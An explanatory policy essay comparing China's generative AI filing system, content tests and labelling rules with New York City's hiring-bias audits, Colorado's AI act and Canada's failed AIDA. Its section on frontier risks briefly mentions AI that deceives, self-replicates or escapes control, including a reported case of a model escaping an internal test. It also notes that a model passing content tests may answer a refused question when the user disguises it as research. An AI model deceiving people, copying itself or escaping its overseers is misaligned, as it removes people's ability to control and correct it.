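The Interim Measures don't explicitly require a company to file before it releases a service. They refer to an older registry for recommendation algorithms, which lets companies file up to ten working days after a service starts. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* explains that regulators built a second, tougher process for generative AI alongside that registry. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, based the article on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring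 2024. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still describe a "dual filing" requirement.

In the second process, a company submits its own assessment, blocked keywords and test questions. It also gives provincial offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, accounts to try the model before release. If officials don't like the answers, they test the model again after the company adjusts it. Some lawyers said the regulator had hired outside agencies for this work.

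Nobody has published what the officials ask. The people Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content would be the main concern, and Euronews (2024) cites a Financial Times report that the questions covered political topics and President Xi Jinping. One company told the Financial Times that its model failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed later after some guesswork.

The published pass marks are therefore only a minimum. Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, reports that NetEase, a technology company, said provincial offices often wanted higher scores. NetEase recommended 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent. It sells help with compliance, so it has a commercial reason to make the process sound demanding, and one of its companies helped draft the national standard.

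Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang has said that many companies merely register their assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan argues that regulators made registration work like a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The lawyers' evidence fits Sheehan's account better, at least for public chatbots in 2024. The lawyers also said the procedure kept changing and could differ from one company to another.

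The number of completed filings has grown quickly. The regulator counted 64 services by December 2023 and 302 a year later (Cui, 2025, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*). By the end of 2025 there were 748 (MLex, 2026, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*). The latest notice puts the total at 1,245 on 31 October 2026, including 133 from the previous two months (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*).

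Another 955 applications had registered through a simpler local procedure for products that call a model with a completed filing, which saves regulators from retesting the model for every app that uses it. Filing has also become faster, at least in Beijing, where officials said in February that the average time had fallen to two months (gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)).

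These figures don't give a pass rate, because the regulator publishes only successful filings. A lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can keep changing the model and trying again. In May 2024 a Chinese news outlet counted 305 models, of which about 45 per cent had completed a filing. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have applied.

Many AI products also seem to operate outside the system. The law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026), reports that the first phase of an enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 rule-breaking AI products by July 2026. That is over six times the number of services and applications on the two lists in October, so many of those products had presumably never filed or registered.

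### Labels on AI-generated content

China's Labelling Measures for AI-generated content and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438, both applied from 1 September 2025, so companies didn't have to wait for a standard after the regulation took effect. The measures require both labels that people can notice and hidden labels in a file's data, and the standard sets out how to add them.

The Interim Measures had already required labels on images and video in 2023, and TC260 had published a voluntary practice guide on labelling by that autumn, as Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes. Companies therefore had a general duty to label and a voluntary method for doing so for about two years before detailed rules became compulsory.

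Regulators began enforcing the new rules within months, and in late 2025 they were pursuing cases over missing visible or hidden labels, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025). In its filing notices, Beijing also tells services already in use to add labels (Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026)). The labelling duty is much easier to enforce than the duty to uphold socialist values, because an inspector can check for a label without deciding whether the content is harmful.

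### Why the tests came quickly

TC260's list of risks closely follows the Interim Measures, so TC260 didn't have to decide from scratch what to forbid. Conventus Law finds that its prohibitions also broadly match older Chinese rules on online content. Internet companies already had to remove such material from their platforms, and keyword lists and human checks are familiar tools for doing so. American officials had a similar advantage in 1967, when they based the first car safety standards on existing engineering practice.

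TC260 was also under state control. The European committee needed consensus among experts from more than 20 countries, while TC260 was supporting a regulation its own government had just issued. About 40 organisations drafted the national standard, including state laboratories, universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, as well as Baidu, DeepSeek and units of Alibaba and Huawei.

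The companies could tell the committee which checks were practical, and they would have to run the tests themselves. They didn't get everything they wanted. An Alibaba cloud company helped draft TC260-003, but in an April 2024 article Alibaba still asked for looser control of training data. The drafting lists include no consumer or civil rights groups, so no drafter had the job of arguing that a chatbot should be free to criticise the government.

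The committee saved the most time by leaving each company to write the questions and its own procedure for judging the answers. The committee set the number of questions and the pass marks. Two companies could reasonably disagree about whether the same answer harms the national image, so their scores aren't comparable. American crash tests once had a similar problem, because two laboratories could build different dummies from the same specification.

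China can tolerate an imprecise test standard because officials also test the models themselves and make the final decision. The standard gives companies a target to prepare for, and regulators decide privately what the target means. A government that had to justify each refusal in public would need a more precise test.

The system has changed how products behave. Euronews reports that China's most popular chatbots decline questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. People who value free expression see this as a harm, and the clear numbers in the test standards make the restriction more effective. A workable test helps a government enforce a rule whether or not the rule is good.

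Compliance with the other parts is less certain. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the duties on copyright and training data sources were hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker suggested that companies could hide data that broke the rules. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

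The public can read GB/T 45654 for free, but some related documents are harder to find. When CSET translated the draft of a companion standard on training data, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, the government had already issued the final version, but CSET had found no public copy of it.

### Frontier risks without a pass mark

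TC260-003 mentions the dangers that worry lawmakers elsewhere but sets no test for them. One sentence calls for companies to be cautious about AI that may deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The draft national standard dropped that sentence, and the final version doesn't list these dangers among its 31 risks.

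Bit Wise points out that the standard's tests use simple questions and answers and don't require red teaming. A model could pass by refusing a direct question, then answer the same question when a user disguises it as academic research. Companies must also monitor what users type, which may catch some of these attempts.

China has addressed frontier risks in a separate series of documents. TC260 led work on the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, which Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls a "toolbox" rather than a new hard law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the second version, released a year later, as a significant change because it added a scheme for grading risks and covered the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

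TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out in September. Its preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself and may develop faster than people can predict and control it. Preventing loss of control is now one of the framework's five principles. Appendices cover how to grade risks and manage those from AI agents. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that warnings from researchers at Anthropic also drew attention in China in September, and that policymakers there had been preparing for some of the same risks.

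A Chinese company can therefore look up how many forbidden questions its chatbot must refuse, but the standard behind the filing system has no equivalent number for hacking or self-replication. TC260 could set one quickly only by choosing a figure without good evidence. The committee could use existing censorship rules to define a bad answer, but no older rule defines how much hacking ability is too much, and a bank of questions can't show whether an agent would copy itself to another server.

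The Interim Measures also don't apply to companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, even though such dangers might first appear in their work. If a Chinese model escaped from an internal test, as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face, the measures might not cover it.

So far, new binding rules have mostly dealt with products that the public uses. Measures on AI services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026, and the regulator counted one such service among the new filings for September and October. Merits & Tree also reports that China's economic planning agency is speeding up work on a general AI law. If that law includes a duty to prevent loss of control, TC260 will have to write a test for loss of control, which China's content rules never defined.

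## New York City, Colorado and Canada without an agreed test

China had pass marks for chatbots less than seven months after its rules took effect. New York City, Colorado and Canada had nothing as specific when they tried to regulate automated decisions about people, such as whom to hire. New York City makes employers publish a ratio but doesn't set an acceptable one. Colorado offered legal protection to companies that followed a general framework, and Canada proposed to decide later which systems its law would cover.

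### The ratio in New York's bias audits

New York's Local Law 144, enacted in late 2021, covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules afterwards. The department held two rounds of public comment and postponed the law's start twice before issuing final rules in April 2023, three months before the law took effect.

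The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get through to the next stage. The auditor then calculates:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool screens 200 men and 150 women, and passes 80 of the men (40 per cent) and 45 of the women (30 per cent), the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. If the tool scores people instead of passing or rejecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

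The ratio comes from guidelines on employee selection that four federal agencies issued in 1978. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities between groups, but it doesn't define a disparity. Just Security explains that the guidelines, written for paper-and-pencil tests, filled this gap by specifying how to compare pass rates, what difference should cause concern and what kind of study shows that a test predicts job performance.

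The second part is known as the four-fifths rule. A ratio below 0.8 suggests that a test may be discriminatory and deserves a closer look, though it isn't proof. The tool in the example would fall below that threshold. When few people take a test, one person can change the result. If 8 of 20 men and 6 of 20 women pass, the ratio is again 0.75, but if one more woman passed, it would rise to 0.875.

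New York City borrowed the formula but set no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.75 must publish that figure, but the city's law doesn't stop it from using the tool. The audit also doesn't have to show that the tool picks good workers. Software that chose applicants at random would be useless for hiring, yet its ratios would be close to 1.

The federal threshold may now disappear. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that in October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* says that the commission voted 2 to 1 for withdrawal on 8 December, and that employers can still be liable for unjustified disparities. New York City has no control over whether the federal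 government keeps the threshold. Without it, employers there would still have to publish their ratios, but readers would lose the usual figure to compare them with.

### What the ratio leaves out

The formula is clear enough for a computer to apply, and the auditing firm Eticas built software to do so. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), its staff describe their difficulties, including the reliability of the data and the groups that the audits left out, neither of which the formula can fix.

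The ratio also depends on which applicants the auditor counts together. Suppose a tool screens 100 men and 100 women for each of two jobs. It passes 40 men and 20 women for the first job, and 20 men and 40 women for the second. For each job, one sex passes at half the rate of the other, a ratio of 0.5. But if the auditor pools the two jobs, 60 men and 60 women have passed, and the ratio is 1.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance doesn't address this difference. The city's worked example appears to merge all the data, even from different employers. A technical standard could settle this in a paragraph, for instance by requiring a separate ratio for each type of job with enough applicants.

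Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, because a ratio based on a few people means little. The omitted groups are mostly indigenous, so the audits provide the least information about some of the people most likely to face discrimination.

The rules leave other decisions to the auditor or a future standards body. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers have not published an audit, so these gaps matter less than they otherwise would.

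### The search for 391 employers' audits

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits in autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list made up mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

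The study found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5 per cent of its sample, and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample leans towards professional jobs, so the rate may differ for shops or warehouses.

The missing audits don't prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have sent notices by email or hidden the audit where a student couldn't find it. Most importantly, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Outsiders can't see how a company weighs a score, so they can't tell whether the company needed an audit. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law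 didn't apply to them.

Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. One company published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the law didn't cover its tool.

The published results also look too good to be representative. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the reports were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed by the same research group said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it.

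The law gives employers a reason to hide bad results. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, although the law doesn't specify whether each tool, job advertisement or applicant counts as a separate violation. A published ratio of 0.7 could help someone bring a federal discrimination case that costs the employer far more. *Null Compliance* can't prove that employers are hiding results, but its figures are what one would expect if they were.

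New York City's law may still have done some good. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York. Whether that reduced discrimination depends on whether its human recruiters are fairer than the tools were. This is hard to check because employers don't have to publish impact ratios for decisions made by people.

### The state comptroller checks the city's work

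In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" in an audit covering July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

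The city mostly waited for complaints, but when the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's general helpline, 75 per cent of the calls didn't reach the right office. The department also hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it judged possible violations.

A better bias test would not have fixed any of this. The city's reviewers and the comptroller's staff applied the same law to the same documents, so the difference came mainly from how carefully they looked. Some of the 17 may turn out not to be violations, but differences of interpretation can't easily explain a gap that large.

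The department accepted most of the recommendations and promised better handling of complaints, written procedures and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It has since gained money, staff, a research division and a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. More inspectors should catch more faulty audits, but they will have a harder time with employers who say the law doesn't cover their tools, unless they investigate how each tool makes decisions.

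### Colorado's law that never took effect

Colorado passed a much broader law in May 2024. It covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, including decisions about jobs, loans, housing and health care. It required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. A company that found and corrected a violation had a legal defence if it also followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or another recognised one.

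The defence would have encouraged companies to look for bias, which is useful. But NIST's framework sets no acceptable level of risk, so the defence would not have defined how much bias they had to remove.

Colorado's 2024 AI act was supposed to apply from 1 February 2026. In August 2025 legislators tried to rewrite it, failed to agree and postponed it to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act in court, and the state suspended enforcement (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). The legislature replaced the act with SB 26-189 on 14 May (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026), so the 2024 duties never applied to anyone.

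Missing guidance was probably a secondary reason for Colorado's delay. NIST had published its framework more than a year before Colorado passed the act, so companies already had a document they could use for the defence. The negotiations in August 2025 broke down over how to divide liability between developers and the businesses that use their systems, which no test could settle. If the lack of guidance had been the main obstacle, the legislature could have kept the duties and waited for the attorney general to explain them. The vagueness of "reasonable care" did make the act's costs harder to predict, which must have helped the people arguing for delay.

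Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI act is due to apply from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes it as narrower than the 2024 act. A company must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain in plain language what part the system played, and they can ask how to correct factual errors in their data. A regulator does not need to measure bias to check whether a company sent these explanations.

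Colorado's law also covers more hiring tools than New York City's. If a recruiter treats a tool's ranking as one of several equally important factors, New York City's law doesn't apply. California's new rules, which take effect on the same day as Colorado's law, don't apply either if the recruiter understands the ranking, considers the other information and has the authority to reject the ranking. Colorado's law covers the tool as long as the ranking is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. That would remove one of the easiest ways for an employer to exempt itself, though an investigator would still need to find out what affected the outcome.

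Even this simpler law has left companies waiting for details. The attorney general published an interim draft of the rules on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complained that the final version would come out only shortly before the law applied. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), it asked for at least twelve months after publication. The attorney general had offered to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber replied that the offer wasn't binding. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations wanted stronger rules.

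The complaint about timing is reasonable, but the delay has little to do with the science of AI. The draft covers questions such as when a system "materially influences" a decision, which lawyers can settle without scientific research. The legislature allowed seven and a half months for the whole process, and preparing the draft took nearly five.

### Canada's unwritten rules

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a larger privacy bill. The act would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. But the bill didn't define those systems, and the innovation department would have set many of the companies' duties later by regulation, without another debate in Parliament.

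Industry, unions, civil society groups and academics all objected to the act. According to Just Security, critics argued that they couldn't evaluate it because its rules didn't exist yet. Banks and unions couldn't tell whether the act would cover credit scoring or protect workers from automated dismissal. Without those rules, Members of Parliament would have been voting mainly on whether to trust the department.

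In a companion document of March 2023, the government defended this as flexibility, arguing that regulations could keep up with a fast-changing technology and fit in with other countries' rules. It promised to consult widely and expected the first regulations to take about two years to prepare after the bill passed.

That is a good argument for leaving test methods out of a statute, since AI tests can become obsolete within months. It is a much weaker argument for not saying whom the law covers, because hiring and lending will still be important decisions however the technology changes. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it listed the high-risk uses and left the technical details to standards bodies. The Canadian government more or less conceded the point in late 2023, when it proposed amendments naming seven classes of high-impact system, including those used in employment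 and health care, a list it could write without new research.

By then the bill was stuck in committee, and it died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament's session ended. Just Security blames the failure on the act's structure, which did give opponents of every kind a shared complaint and delay the government. But the session's early end would have killed any bill still in committee, and C-27 also contained disputed privacy rules, so the unwritten regulations were only part of the cause.

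### What a better test would have changed

An agreed test would have solved fewer of these problems than the phrase "missing standards" suggests.

| Problem | Main cause |
|---|---|
| New York's pooled ratios can hide bias in particular jobs | Missing standard |
| New York sets no acceptable ratio | Drafting: a threshold existed and the city didn't adopt it |
| Nobody can tell which New York employers need an audit | Drafting |
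| The city found one problem where the comptroller's staff found at least 17 | Enforcement |
| Colorado's 2024 duties never applied | Mostly political disagreement over the duties |
| Canada's bill didn't say which systems it covered | Drafting |

New York's missing threshold is the most debatable entry. *Null Compliance* suggests an improved law could set a minimum ratio, even though any number would be "fundamentally arbitrary and blunt". A minimum would at least give employers a reason to replace a biased tool. But if employers could still decide whether the law covered them, those with the worst ratios would have even more reason to say it didn't. The city would need to settle the scope first, and the paper proposes covering any system that reduces an applicant to a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it.

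They also want all audits published in one place and in the same format. The city could do both without improving the ratio, and could then see which tools perform badly and whether they get better. It is still gathering evidence. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research into how these tools affect employees, more than four years after the city enacted Local Law 144.
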